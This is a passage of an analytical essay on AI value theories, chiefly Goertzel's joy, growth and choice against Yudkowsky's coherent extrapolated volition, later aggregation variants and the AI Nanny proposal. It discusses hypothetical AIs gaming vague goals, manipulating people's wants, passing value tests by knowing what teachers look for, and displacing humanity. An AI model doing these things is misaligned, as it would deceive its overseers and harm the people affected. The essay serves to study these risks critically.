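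Yudkowsky argued that people's wishes would agree more than people expect. He said that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add together because both men loved everyone. This argument works if most people, on reflection, would rather hate less. Yudkowsky thought they would, but he admitted that he was relying on intuition and called such reasoning worthless.

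Goertzel's second objection was that he disagreed with most of humanity. Most people believe in God and think it is good that they do, so belief in God would count as humane. Goertzel thought the belief contained some valuable spiritual intuitions, but that nearly all ethical systems that included it had done overwhelming harm. He considered it his duty to keep the belief out of any AGI.

CEV has a good answer to part of this objection. Someone who believes in a God who does not exist is mistaken, like Fred with his boxes, and would give up the belief if better informed. If God does exist, Goertzel is the one who is mistaken. But if people who knew all the facts still wanted a religious way of life, the AI would act on their wish and not on Goertzel's. Yudkowsky accepted the same risk for himself. He wrote "the hell with it" about the possibility that he belonged to a libertarian 5% of humanity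 and had thrown away the chance to free everyone.

Goertzel foresaw that someone might define humaneness as what people would wish to be if they were wiser. He replied that "wiser" already requires an ethical standard beyond what humans are or wish to be. Samantha Atkins, who sent Yudkowsky questions about CEV, raised a related point, suggesting that the best vision of the future might belong to a few rare individuals. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can find out what "wiser" means only by looking at human judgements, and that it has to start from a person's current self. For example, it can ask what Fred would call wise if he knew more and thought faster, and then ask what that improved Fred would call wise.

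This is a strong reply, because knowing more and thinking faster are easier to specify than being wise. But someone still has to decide whether these changes are improvements and in what order to make them, and a different order might produce a different Fred. Goertzel was in no better position, though, since he held that the choice of a first principle cannot be rational.

Goertzel also argued that the mass of humanity had changed its mind many times, for example about slavery. Enough information and discussion might have freed people from such delusions sooner, but he saw no political institution capable of managing this. An AGI might manage it, and would need values to guide it. He thought an AGI that started with Voluntary Joyous Growth would be more likely to help people become wise and humane than one that started with human nature as it stands.

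He added that his AI would create a Humane AI anyway if doing so would make people happier, help them grow and be something they chose. Equally, CEV would adopt joy, growth and choice if people would want those values on reflection. The two approaches therefore lead to different results when one of them is wrong. CEV could discover something that people would care about after reflection but that Goertzel's list omits. If people would still want something terrible after reflection, Goertzel's principle might resist it while CEV carried it out.

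### When most people want something terrible

Yudkowsky gave an example of the second danger that he called "a real possibility". Suppose that only 20% of people care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might support a rule that anyone can do anything with a computer they own, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule's supporters would lose nothing and would outnumber the objectors.

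Christian Rovner, another questioner, found this disturbing and wanted some rights to hold regardless of what the majority thought. Yudkowsky refused to write any into the starting procedure. He thought that if he drew up ten inalienable rights he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. At most he would allow a "Last Judge", a trusted person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but could not otherwise direct the AI.

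Goertzel's principle does better in this case. It values choice for sentient beings, so the tortured minds would count from the start, whoever created them. CEV begins with the humans alive today, and whether anybody else matters depends on their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky argued that any such rule in the starting procedure might exclude something better. That is reasonable when people disagree about the rule, but it is hard to believe that a ban on torturing innocent minds could be one of his three mistakes.

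### Who chooses the values

Goertzel recognised that it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" for him to judge most of humanity wrong on major questions. His own list of values raises the same issue, since he based it on his reactions to imagined futures.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to test such choices. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superhuman AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He asked what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew like himself. Neither side would accept the other's holy book or philosophy, but each could advise the other to extrapolate the wishes of the whole human race. He then tried to follow the advice he would give.

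By this test Goertzel's proposal does badly. He would hardly want devout programmers to build their favourite principles into an AI, and they could object to his principles in the same way. CEV does better, although Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and its programmers still have to choose how to extrapolate and whose minds to include.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that the result of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be morally authoritative. When Philip Sutton, who had objected to Goertzel's neglect of preservation, asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the CEV, Yudkowsky said he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it.

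Goertzel did not want to impose his list either, and hoped a broad group would decide. He planned to do the research, present the findings to the public and run an educational programme so that as many informed people as possible could take part. He expected many of them to ask for a guarantee that they could go on living as they were, which he did not think anyone could give. That left lying to people, persuading them that the risk was worth taking, or going ahead against their will. He favoured persuasion, based on his own values.

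A broad group drawn from a mostly religious world might choose a principle that includes God, which is in tension with Goertzel's complaint about God. He relied on education and discussion to improve people's judgement before they chose, while Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict the effect of much the same things.

### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Six years later, Goertzel (2010) proposed an alternative that starts from human goals in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. He changed Yudkowsky's story about murder into one about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. An AI looks into his mind, discovers that she reminds him of his mother, and calculates that a more mature Fred would be disgusted by the match. It concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way, and supposed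 that most people would feel the same.

The example is effective, though somewhat unfair to CEV. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on wishes that humanity shared, and he suggested it set a few background rules rather than manage individual lives. He also wrote that a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. An AI following CEV would interfere with the wedding only if people in general wanted it to intervene in such cases.

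Goertzel's other criticisms are harder to answer. Fred could grow into many different people, depending on what happens to him, and an average of them would depend on the method of averaging. Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Part of being Fred is also finding out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way, and an AI that arranges the world around that conclusion deprives him of the discovery. Yudkowsky's measure of spread accounts for the uncertainty about who Fred would become, but not for the value of making the discovery himself.

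Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) therefore uses "volition" in the ordinary sense of what someone chooses. Goertzel called a person's combined goals and beliefs a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". He included beliefs because people usually define their goals in terms that depend on them. Given a population, the AI searches for a single gobs that scores as well as possible on four criteria:

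- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning that a short description can capture it
- average similarity to the gobses that people actually have
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs.

Goertzel listed the many settings that somebody would have to choose, including the kind of average. These choices can change which candidate wins. For example, suppose there are ten people and two candidate gobses. The first has a similarity of 0.9 to nine people's views and 0.1 to the tenth person's, and the second has a similarity of 0.7 to everyone's. An ordinary average gives the first 0.82 and the second 0.7, so the first wins despite matching the tenth person's views poorly. A harmonic average, which penalises low scores more heavily, gives the first only 0.5, so the second wins.

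Goertzel called these settings "a feature not a bug". They let different groups use the method to produce different human-friendly goals and argue about the results. In February 2004 he had criticized humaneness for a similar dependence on the choice of algorithm. His new position is fair as long as people understand that the method alone does not determine the values.

Whether CAV would include belief in God depends on how its criteria are weighted. Similarity to what people think favours the belief, while the evidence criterion may count against it. Goertzel accepted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's "bad" side than CEV would. He preferred that to replacing human growth with a prediction of where it would end, because CAV could change along with humanity. He also suggested sampling people's goals when they were in a reflective mood rather than a rage, which brings CAV a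 little closer to Yudkowsky's method.

Goertzel had some experimental evidence for his doubts about extrapolation. Using PLN, a program for reasoning with probabilities, he had started with inconsistent sets of beliefs and repaired them one belief at a time. This series of sensible corrections sometimes ended very far from the original beliefs, even when a consistent set existed close by. He gave no figures and acknowledged that this was not the same as CEV.

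Goertzel thought people could already build a small prototype of CAV, using simple agents with goals and beliefs that a programmer had written in logical form. A version for humanity would have to wait for a good understanding of the brain and safe ways to scan it. Tim Tyler, commenting on the post, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scans. Another reader, Ed Porter, pointed out that the criteria ignored how much people cared about each goal, so a minority's desperate need might count for no more than a majority's mild preference. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in CEV by giving strong wishes more influence.

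### Blending, and a new meaning for "Friendly"

Goertzel renamed the idea in 2012 because readers had confused aggregating values with averaging them. *Coherent Blended Volition*, an entry on LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, describes the new version as a "conceptual blend", a notion Goertzel borrowed from research on creativity. For the two people who disagreed about building a town in a valley, an average might be half a town, while a blend might put the whole town on the ridge above the valley. Good compromises often work this way, but somebody has to judge which blend does justice to both sides.

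Goertzel also adopted Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI." In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he observed that nobody had specified exactly what it meant and offered joy, growth and freedom as a clarification. A Friendly AI would promote human joy and growth, individual and collective, and respect people's autonomy. This is noticeably closer to Yudkowsky's view than the 2004 essay, in which joy and growth were good wherever in the universe they occurred.

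Goertzel remained critical of what he called the "Scary Idea" of Yudkowsky's institute, that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He thought that human values were fairly robust, that "Friendliness to humans" was a nebulous goal, and that provable safety might not be feasible. He wanted researchers to build early AGI systems and study their ethics by experiment. The economist Robin Hanson, who quoted the critique in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, was also sceptical of Friendly AI, and thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

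Experiments of this kind could show which values an AI keeps and how it behaves when it has them, but not which values it ought to have. To choose those, the experimenters would still need either a list like Goertzel's or a method like Yudkowsky's for consulting people.

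## Are the three values too vague to guide a machine?

A list of values is useful only if a machine can act on it. People can use loose words like "joy" because they fill the gaps from experience. An AI might fill them differently, and if it were powerful enough, nobody could correct it. Joy, growth and choice each raise their own difficulties, though growth is the easiest to define.

### Measuring growth

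Growth in Goertzel's sense means more pattern, so an AI would need some way to measure pattern. Goertzel tried to supply one in *The Hidden Pattern*. He defined a pattern in a thing as a process that produces the thing and is simpler than it. For example, writing the digits 100 a thousand times gives a string of 3,000 digits. If a program only 200 digits long can print that string, the program is a pattern in it.

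Goertzel also gave each pattern an "intensity" between 0 and 1. When the program reproduces the thing exactly, the formula is

intensity = (complexity of the thing − complexity of the program) ÷ complexity of the thing

If complexity is measured by length, the intensity here is 2,800 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.93. Goertzel's own version gives 0.8, apparently because he counted the string as 1,000 digits long. When a program produces only an approximation, he multiplies the result by a second factor that falls as the error grows. So a program that draws a black square can still be a pattern in a picture of a black square surrounded by scribbles.

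The definition handles random noise well. Almost no random string can be generated by a program much shorter than itself, so an AI could not produce growth by filling the universe with static, even though static is always new.

Things that are orderly but worthless are more of a problem. The repeated 100s score 0.93, while a poem of the same length might score only 0.5 if its shortest description were half as long as the poem. Goertzel could reply that he defined complexity as the total amount of pattern in a thing, and that the poem contains many more patterns. But the AI would then have to add patterns together, which is the hardest part of the theory.

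An AI could fill a library with blocks of 3,000 digits, each made by repeating a different string of twenty 0s and 1s. There are 1,048,576 such strings. If every block contains a pattern of intensity 0.93 and the AI adds up the intensities, the library scores nearly a million. But one short program could print the whole library, so a measure that allowed for the similarity between blocks might give it a score not much above 1.

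Goertzel saw that it makes little sense to add up nearly identical patterns, but he knew of no simple way to subtract the overlap. He admitted that his definitions were messy and involved many "seemingly arbitrary choices". He also noted that no program can always find all the important patterns in a thing, so any real AI would have to search a limited range, and its estimate of growth would depend on that range.

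Arbitrary choices of this kind matter more for an AI than for a philosopher, because an AI trying to maximise growth would look for whatever its measure overrates, and a library like this one is easy to build. Goertzel later required new patterns to develop out of old ones, but that does not exclude the library, because each unit could be the previous one with a single digit changed. He also wanted the old patterns to be improved, which again raises the question of what counts as better.

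The measure also depends on who is using it. Goertzel pointed out that the series 1, 2, 4, 8 has an obvious pattern for him but perhaps none for a young child. He concluded that an AI with a very different sense of what is simple would see different things as growing, joyful and free. He did not think people could restrict a superhuman AI to their own sense of simplicity, so he proposed that it should at least count as simple anything that humans find simple.

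A broad definition of growth would let the AI recognise growth wherever people do, but the AI might also see growth in many other places. If growth were easier to produce in some of those places, the AI could satisfy its goal there and neglect everything people recognise as growth.

### Joy without an agreed definition

Goertzel called defining happiness a serious problem in 2004, and two years later he defined joy as what happens when a system's response to achieving its goals overwhelms the whole system. By this definition, the simplest way to make people joyful might be to give them very easy goals. He also described "spiritual joy", a harmony between a mind and the world around it, but an AI could produce that harmony by changing the mind to fit the world.

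In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm examined how much depends on how pleasure is defined. They imagined a "machine superoptimizer" that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Research they cite describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. If programmers defined pleasure by what neuroscience knows about the human brain, the machine could alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground received the maximum gloss. If they defined it more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's signal to the highest possible number.

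Muehlhauser and Helm do not mention Goertzel. They are arguing here against the view that only pleasure matters, which he also rejected. Growth and choice both count against these outcomes, since a person lying on the ground in bliss is not developing and did not choose to be there.

Growth gives little protection, however, because it could take place elsewhere in the universe. Only choice would then count against altering people's brains.

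Goertzel's idea of leaving the definition to the AI is sensible up to a point, since a superhuman AI would know far more about brains than its programmers did. But an investigator needs some way to recognise the right answer. Chemists could find out what water is because people largely agreed about which samples were water, but people agree much less about which states count as happiness. Some would call the person on the ground happy, and others would say that something had gone badly wrong. A brain scan could describe the person's state in perfect detail without settling the dispute.

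The AI would therefore have to study what people mean by happiness and which kinds they care about after reflection. This is close to Yudkowsky's method. Goertzel also did not say how the AI should act before it finished this study. If it started maximising its best guess, an early mistake could be permanent.

### Choice and the shaping of wants

In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel explained that a mind chooses by modelling several possible futures and using those models to guide what it does. To value choice is therefore to value systems that work this way. A chess program roughly qualifies, because it looks ahead through possible positions before it moves, so an AI could increase the amount of choice in the universe by running enormous numbers of chess programs. The definition also doesn't cover whether anyone respects the choices these systems make.

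The 2004 wording, that sentient beings should be allowed to choose their own destiny, is better because it excludes the chess programs if they are not sentient, but it does not address influence over what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a machine that tries to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Because people's desires conflict and one person's success is often another's disappointment, it might be easier for the machine to rewire everybody to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to build a utopia for people as they are.

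Goertzel could object that nobody chose to be rewired. Gentler methods are harder to rule out on that basis. Suppose an AI wants to use the coast where a fishing village stands. It opens excellent schools inland, helps the children make friends in the city, and tells them fascinating stories about every career except fishing. Thirty years later the whole village has moved away. Nobody forced them to leave, and they may well be happier.

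Any AI that talked to people would shape what they want, as parents and teachers shape what children want. So an AI that respects choice has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and Goertzel's 2004 essay gives no way to do this.

It can also be hard to tell what a person has chosen. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the man to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other one. Few men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One man, for example, said he liked the woman's smile, although he had chosen a woman with a solemn expression.

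An AI that wanted to respect such a man's choice would have to decide between the face he pointed at and the preference he later defended. But the experiment involved a trivial choice made within seconds, and people probably know much better whether they want to stay alive or keep their homes. Goertzel himself thought that people's reasons usually follow decisions the rest of the brain has already made, and that free will as people ordinarily picture it is largely an illusion. This makes choice harder to define as a value, but most people would still object if somebody else made their decisions.

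### Weights and conflicts

Even if all three values were perfectly defined, an AI would still need weights and scales for them. In the earlier example of static bliss, replacement and coexistence, the choice of weights and scales affected whether humans survived. The three values have no common unit, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone decides how much pattern counts the same as a given amount of joy.

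Goertzel did not propose a scale, so a programmer would not know which numbers to enter. He wrote that the need to balance three values might seem unfortunate, or might make the principle a more "subtle, intricate and fascinating attractor".

In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015), John Gray Cox, who teaches at the College of the Atlantic, argued that the best-known principles in moral philosophy, Kant's categorical imperative and Bentham's greatest happiness principle, are too ambiguous to program except in improvised ways. His objection applies to joy, growth and choice as well, though he was not criticising Goertzel. He quoted with approval an article in which Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed ways of making friendly AI more likely.

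Cox wanted AGIs to learn negotiation and conflict resolution, and to do unto others "as they would have us do unto them". One of his examples comes from a Harvard class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked students to imagine a doctor with four dying patients, each in need of an organ, and one healthy patient who could supply all four. One student suggested taking the organs from one of the dying patients and saving the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the philosophical point. Cox thought ethics should teach this kind of thinking, since a person who finds a new option may not have to choose between the old ones.

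An AI with Goertzel's values could use the same approach. If growth and choice conflicted over the fishing village, it could look for another coast. The weights would then matter in fewer cases, and talking to the people affected would settle what "choice" meant in each case without a general definition. But negotiation protects people less when they have nothing to bargain with. Cox himself mentions the Athenians, who told the weakly defended people of Melos that the strong take what they can.

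### What a short list leaves out

Better definitions might make the three values less vague, but they would not help if the list was too short. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that an AI given only some of the things people want would disregard the rest. People who study AI risk use the term "fragility of value" for the general idea that leaving out one value can ruin the result, even if all the others are right.

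Suppose a maximising AI has 100 units of resources and people care about four things, but only three of them add to the AI's score. Any unit spent on the fourth could have raised the score instead, so the best plan spends nothing on it unless doing so helps the other three. A person who forgets to list something usually still cares about it, but the AI does not.

For example, most people want their friends to be real. Real friends are sometimes busy, dull or in a bad mood. An AI could secretly replace a woman's oldest friend with an imitation who was always interested and always had something new to teach her. She would be happier, learn more and still choose to meet her friend every week.

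Goertzel could say that this violates choice, because she wanted to meet the real friend. That is a good answer, but only if "choice" means a choice made with knowledge of the facts, which he had not specified. A defender can usually save the list this way, by reading a missing value into one of the three words, but each addition gives a machine more to learn. The list is short only if joy, growth and choice are defined narrowly, and then it leaves out a great deal of what people would want it to include.

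Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the problem with a "Golem Genie", an immensely powerful being that follows instructions literally, like the golem in some stories from Jewish folklore. The genie will return in fifty years, and whoever summoned it must then give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If it were told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would end badly, and they invite readers to try others.

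Goertzel's principle does poorly in this test because the genie could not begin until someone had defined and weighted the three values, and some of the possible definitions and weights are disastrous. But Goertzel expected to raise an AI among people and teach it, so he could deny that it would be as literal as the genie in the test.

Muehlhauser and Helm also use brain research to argue that human values are complex. The brain seems to have at least two systems for judging what is worth doing. One repeats whatever worked before out of habit, and the other plans towards goals. How much people value something also shifts with circumstances, such as what they are paying attention to or whether they own it.

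This is good evidence that human values can't be copied in a few lines, but Goertzel was not trying to copy them. Muehlhauser and Helm also allow that people's values might become simpler if people knew more and resolved their contradictions, so a short list could turn out to be right.

Goertzel's own method makes the objection hard for him to dismiss, though. He chose his values by ruling out futures he disliked, which doesn't show that three values are enough. If he would also dislike a future in which people's friends are secretly imitations, he needs to add a value or define the existing ones more fully.

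### The comparison with Popper

Goertzel did not reply directly to these objections in 2004, but his comparison between ethics and science suggests a reply. In his version of Popper's maxim, scientists should make conjectures with more "empirical content" than earlier ones. A theory's empirical content is roughly how much it rules out. "The planets move in ellipses" has more content than "the planets move in closed curves", because more observations would refute it. Goertzel pointed out that scientists have often misjudged empirical content, and that how well the rule works depends on the community that applies it. He proposed adding that the judges should be a community of minds whose intelligence and self-awareness are increasing.

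The suggested defence is that science has done very well with a loose rule, so ethics might too. Physicists don't wait for philosophers to finish defining empirical content. The rule gives their work a direction, and they understand the rule better as they go along. Joy, growth and choice could guide an AI in the same way.

The comparison leaves out how scientists use the rule. A machine that only maximised empirical content would keep making exact guesses, for example that 3.71 millimetres of rain will fall on Paris tomorrow, because an exact guess rules out more than a cautious one. Smigrodzki's alternative, to create conjectures that come true, would let the machine predict forever that the sun will rise. Scientists do neither, because they spent years learning from others which questions are worthwhile.

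Scientists also work among rivals eager to find their mistakes, and an experiment can fail however much its designers want it to succeed. When a university rewards a simple measure, such as the number of papers published, some researchers split one study into several papers. Loose standards work in science partly because few people pursue them single-mindedly and others can object when somebody does.

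Goertzel recognises part of this in his added clause about a community of judges. The clause would help if an AI lived among many minds able to criticise and stop it, but a single AI far more powerful than everyone else would judge its own success. Ethics also has no obvious equivalent of a failed experiment. If an AI misunderstood joy, the people affected could complain, but they would not do so if the AI had altered what they wanted.

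### Teaching by example

In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel wrote that explicit definitions are of limited use in passing on an ethic, that examples matter more, and that working through real situations together matters most. Children learn what kindness is in much the same way, though hardly any of them could define it.

Muehlhauser and Helm reject this approach for a superoptimizer. A machine that learns from cases may pick up some accidental feature that the cases share, and a superhuman machine would create situations unlike any it had been taught about. They quote a story in which the army trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well until researchers showed it new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may be a legend,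 but any system that learns from examples could make the same kind of mistake.

Goertzel's plan reduces this danger, because teachers who also studied the inside of the AI's mind might notice that it had learned the equivalent of shadows. This precaution does not cover an AI that has become much more intelligent than its teachers and acts in circumstances they cannot imagine.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a design has to be explicit to be safe. But by their own argument, nobody has yet written an explicit moral theory that they would trust a genie to enforce, and even in a plain rule such as "do not harm humans", the words "harm" and "humans" are hard to define. So their criticism applies to concrete rules as well as to Goertzel's abstract values. They hope researchers can work out what people would want under better conditions, though they list many unanswered questions about how to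 do it.

Teaching words by example has also worked better than critics of the time might have expected. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and can recognize ordinary cases of happiness or coercion much as people do. Companies now give some of them written principles in everyday language. Vague words are therefore much less of an obstacle than they were for programmers in 2004, at least in ordinary cases.

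### Knowing what a word means and caring about it

Understanding a value is only part of what Goertzel needs. The AI also has to be motivated by the value as people understand it.

Bill Hibbard came close to this distinction in a dispute with Yudkowsky over an AI that fills space with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called the example contradictory because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard is surely right that such an AI could tell them apart. It would also know that its makers had wanted people to be happy.

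The AI might still make smiley faces. If its training had given it the goal of producing a certain shape, it could learn what its makers had meant without changing that goal. People are often in a similar position. A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, and plenty of people who know this still enjoy artificially sweetened drinks.

Hibbard's argument is stronger if the AI's goal refers to happiness itself and the AI keeps trying to find out what that is. Its behaviour would then change as its understanding improved, so a clever AI would be safer than a stupid one. Goertzel's suggestion that the AI should investigate happiness before maximising it fits this approach. But the rewards he planned for Novamente track the system's own pleasant states, so an AI driven by them could understand human joy very well without caring about it.

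Asking an AI what joy, growth and choice mean would therefore be a poor test of its values. Its teachers would need to see what it did when it could raise a measure of a value without promoting the value itself, for instance by drugging people so that they reported more happiness. But an AI that understood what its teachers were looking for could choose not to drug people just so that it would pass.

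## Would humans be left behind?

In February 2004 Goertzel made two statements about Joyous Growth, the principle that names only happiness and growth, that seem to contradict each other. On the 2nd, he told SL4 that Friendly AI was "basically compatible" with it. On the 17th, in the essay, he called it "definitively un-Friendly" and thought that a universe following it would not be very likely to keep the human race.

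An AI devoted to joy and growth could adopt Friendly AI as its working ethics, but those values would give it no reason to keep that ethics if another served them better. If it was kind to people only because kindness promoted joy and growth, it would stop when it found that using the matter in their bodies for something else would promote them more.

### What choice protects

Goertzel added choice largely to close this gap, but a large enough gain in joy and growth can still outweigh people's choices.

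Choice also protects individuals rather than humanity as a whole. A language can die out because one family after another raises its children in a more useful one, even though hardly anyone wants the language to disappear. Humanity could end in the same way, even if the AI respected every choice. If superhuman life were attractive, a few more people might leave ordinary human life every year, until those who stayed could no longer find partners or keep a town going. Goertzel would probably accept this outcome, since he saw no intrinsic value in preserving the past, but someone who thinks the species matters in itself would not.

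The Damien Broderick novel that gave Goertzel the word "Transcension" contains a harder case. In it, a superhuman AI rules the Earth and eventually decides that maintaining human lives does not fit its other goals. Before it moves on to a different order of being, it uploads everyone, transferring their minds into digital form, so that it can more easily keep them safe and help them develop. Goertzel considered this future more ethically nuanced than those other futurists had described, but he did not test it against his own principle.

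Joy and growth give the AI no reason to hold back, because the uploaded people might be happier and more creative than before. Only choice counts against the plan, and only for people who refuse. If a thousand farmers wanted to stay in their fields, the AI would have to keep a living planet for them, which would greatly reduce growth, and the weights on the three values might still favour moving them. The values also do not settle whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original, and if it is not, the AI would have killed everybody while trying to keep them safe.

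### The "Tao of Speciecide"

The essay's most notorious passage concerns humans who choose to disappear. Goertzel began with the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that most people die badly because they do not know when or how to die, and that a mature mind would choose its time and make its death as beautiful as its life. Goertzel extended this idea to the whole species, imagining that humanity would recognise it had made itself obsolete and end itself gracefully. He called this wisdom the "Tao of Speciecide" because he pictured the species going along with the nature of the universe, in which the old gives way to the new.

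He then asked whether this conflicts with compassion. He answered that Voluntary Joyous Growth counts against extinguishing beings without their permission. But if a species wanted to annihilate itself because something better could use its mass-energy, he thought it would be compassionate to let it.

Goertzel immediately explained that he was being "intentionally outrageous". He did not want the human race to end itself, for beauty or to make room for more intelligent beings, and he had "a tremendous affection for us hypercerebrated ape-beings". He had written the passage to counter what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans. He found some beauty both in Friendly AI and in a species choosing its own end, but was not strongly drawn to either. He did not know whether humanity's survival was best in some general sense, but he had a strong personal bias in favour of it and said he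 would never act against his own species.

It would be unfair to treat the passage as Goertzel's plan, but its argument from consent deserves an answer because it is the only one he offers for letting humanity end. Nietzsche's mature mind decides for itself, but a species has no single mind, so someone has to count its members' choices. If a majority is enough, people who want to live will die because they lost a vote. If everyone has to agree, one refusal prevents the ending, and small children cannot meaningfully consent at all. A strict reading of choice would therefore almost never permit the graceful ending Goertzel imagined.

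In the essay's closing pages, Goertzel wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth mattered much more to him than whether the human race continued for millions of years. He listed things he loved about people, including literature, families, rock bands and research teams, and concluded that they matter most for the joy, growth and freedom they express. He still wanted people to do their best to preserve the freedom to be human.

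Many people would rank these the other way round. Someone whose village choir has folded is not much consoled to hear that singing is flourishing elsewhere, because she misses that choir. Goertzel's view suits a person deciding what to wish for the universe after everyone now alive has died, but it is a much less persuasive reason to risk the lives of people who are attached to particular things and to one another.

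### Asking people first

Goertzel's practical proposals were gentler than his philosophy. He compared two ways of launching a Transcension guided by his principle. In the first, the AI would only follow the principle. In the second, it would also make every possible effort to let people go on living on Earth as they do now, if they wished. He favoured the second because more people would accept it, and he assumed this would greatly improve the odds of success.

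Suppose, for illustration, that the first outcome is worth 100 and has a 20% chance of happening, while the second is worth 90 and has a 50% chance. Their expected values are 20 and 45, so the more considerate plan is better even for someone who regards the survival of ordinary human life as a slight loss.

Goertzel did not expect the second plan to please everybody. He thought that people would resist a Transcension no matter how inoffensive it was. The US government had outlawed hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, had faced a stream of lawsuits.

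This argument presents protecting ordinary life as a way to win support, so it doesn't apply if the builders don't need support. Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel pointed out that a small group could create AGI and have a decisive effect on the world even if most people disliked it. In that case, only the value of choice would give the builders a reason to be considerate.

Since nobody could guarantee that people would be able to go on living as they were, Goertzel wanted to persuade the majority to accept the risk, without lying to them or overriding them. If they agreed, he wrote, "democracy is satisfied and growth is satisfied". He was optimistic because people had embraced nearly every technology, often after initial scepticism.

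People usually came to accept earlier technologies after watching others use them, but nobody can watch a Transcension from a safe distance before deciding whether to have one. Majority support is also not the same as respecting each person's choice. If 70% of people accepted the risk, the other 30% would have to run it too, and Goertzel did not say what the AI's builders would owe them. The gentler plan is mainly for people who want no part in a Transcension, but it would be an attempt to help them, with no guarantee of success.

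### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

Goertzel did not think people could avoid the risk by doing nothing. Molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and advanced genetic engineering might one day let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. Goertzel listed six responses:

1. give up advanced technology
2. change human culture so that people have less urge to destroy
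3. develop safeguards against abuse
4. change human brains or genes
5. let AGIs that are less destructive than people control the dangerous technologies
6. build an AGI that guards against danger but does not improve itself.

He considered the last three the most promising. He thought people would not give up technologies they enjoyed, and he had little faith in perfecting human beings by social means, having grown up among Marxists. Safeguards seemed to him workable only under a worldwide police state, and perhaps not even then.

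The sixth response is "AI Big Brother", which Goertzel also called the Singularity Steward. This AI would be somewhat smarter than people, would depend on them for its survival, and would try to keep itself and humanity much as they were. It would search surveillance data for anyone developing dangerous technology, and might learn to scan everybody's brain as they thought. In an extreme case, it might alter the brains of researchers who were determined to launch a Singularity. Goertzel disliked the idea because it conflicted with growth, choice and happiness, but he respected it as a consistent option.

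He could also imagine a steward ruling over a utopia. Freed from want, people might live in small city-states with others who shared their way of life, and growth could continue in mathematics, music and art. The steward would override human choices only to prevent disasters that might end the species. It could help selected scientists study a Transcension slowly, and its hard-wired code would allow one only if the steward and the vast majority of humans agreed.

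For people who want to stay human, the steward is the safer design because its purpose is to look after them, while AI Buddha would weigh their wishes against everything else. The greater danger would come from whoever built the steward. Goertzel expected that some power bloc would probably create one to serve its own interests. He hoped instead that the world's political systems would become more rational first, or that a small, well-meaning group, perhaps within the United Nations, would build it.

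He proposed to choose between the two designs in five steps:

1. Study AI below human level and other Transcension technologies as fast and as carefully as possible, because people might otherwise develop nanotechnology or radical genetic engineering first.
2. Present the findings to the public, and educate as many people as possible so that they can judge.
3. If self-modifying AGI looks too dangerous, build a steward, keep politics from sabotaging it, and continue the research slowly.
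4. If the dangers look acceptable compared with other dangers, create AGIs as fast as possible and teach them the chosen ethical system and principles.
5. "In either case: Hope for the best!"

The second step gives people a say, but the third and fourth depend on how dangerous AGI seems. The plan does not cover the case where the public understands the findings, agrees that the dangers are tolerable, and still does not want a Transcension. Elsewhere in the essay Goertzel opposed launching one against people's will, so he would presumably have kept trying to persuade them. He also did not say who would compare the dangers, and a team that had spent years building an AGI would have a strong motive to find them acceptable.

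### The AI Nanny

By 2011 Goertzel had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards the steward. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a system perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. He compared it to a nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. Its programmed goals would include

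- not changing those goals, and not raising its own intelligence quickly
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common necessities
- preventing any technology that would threaten its other goals
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- staying open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
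- handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

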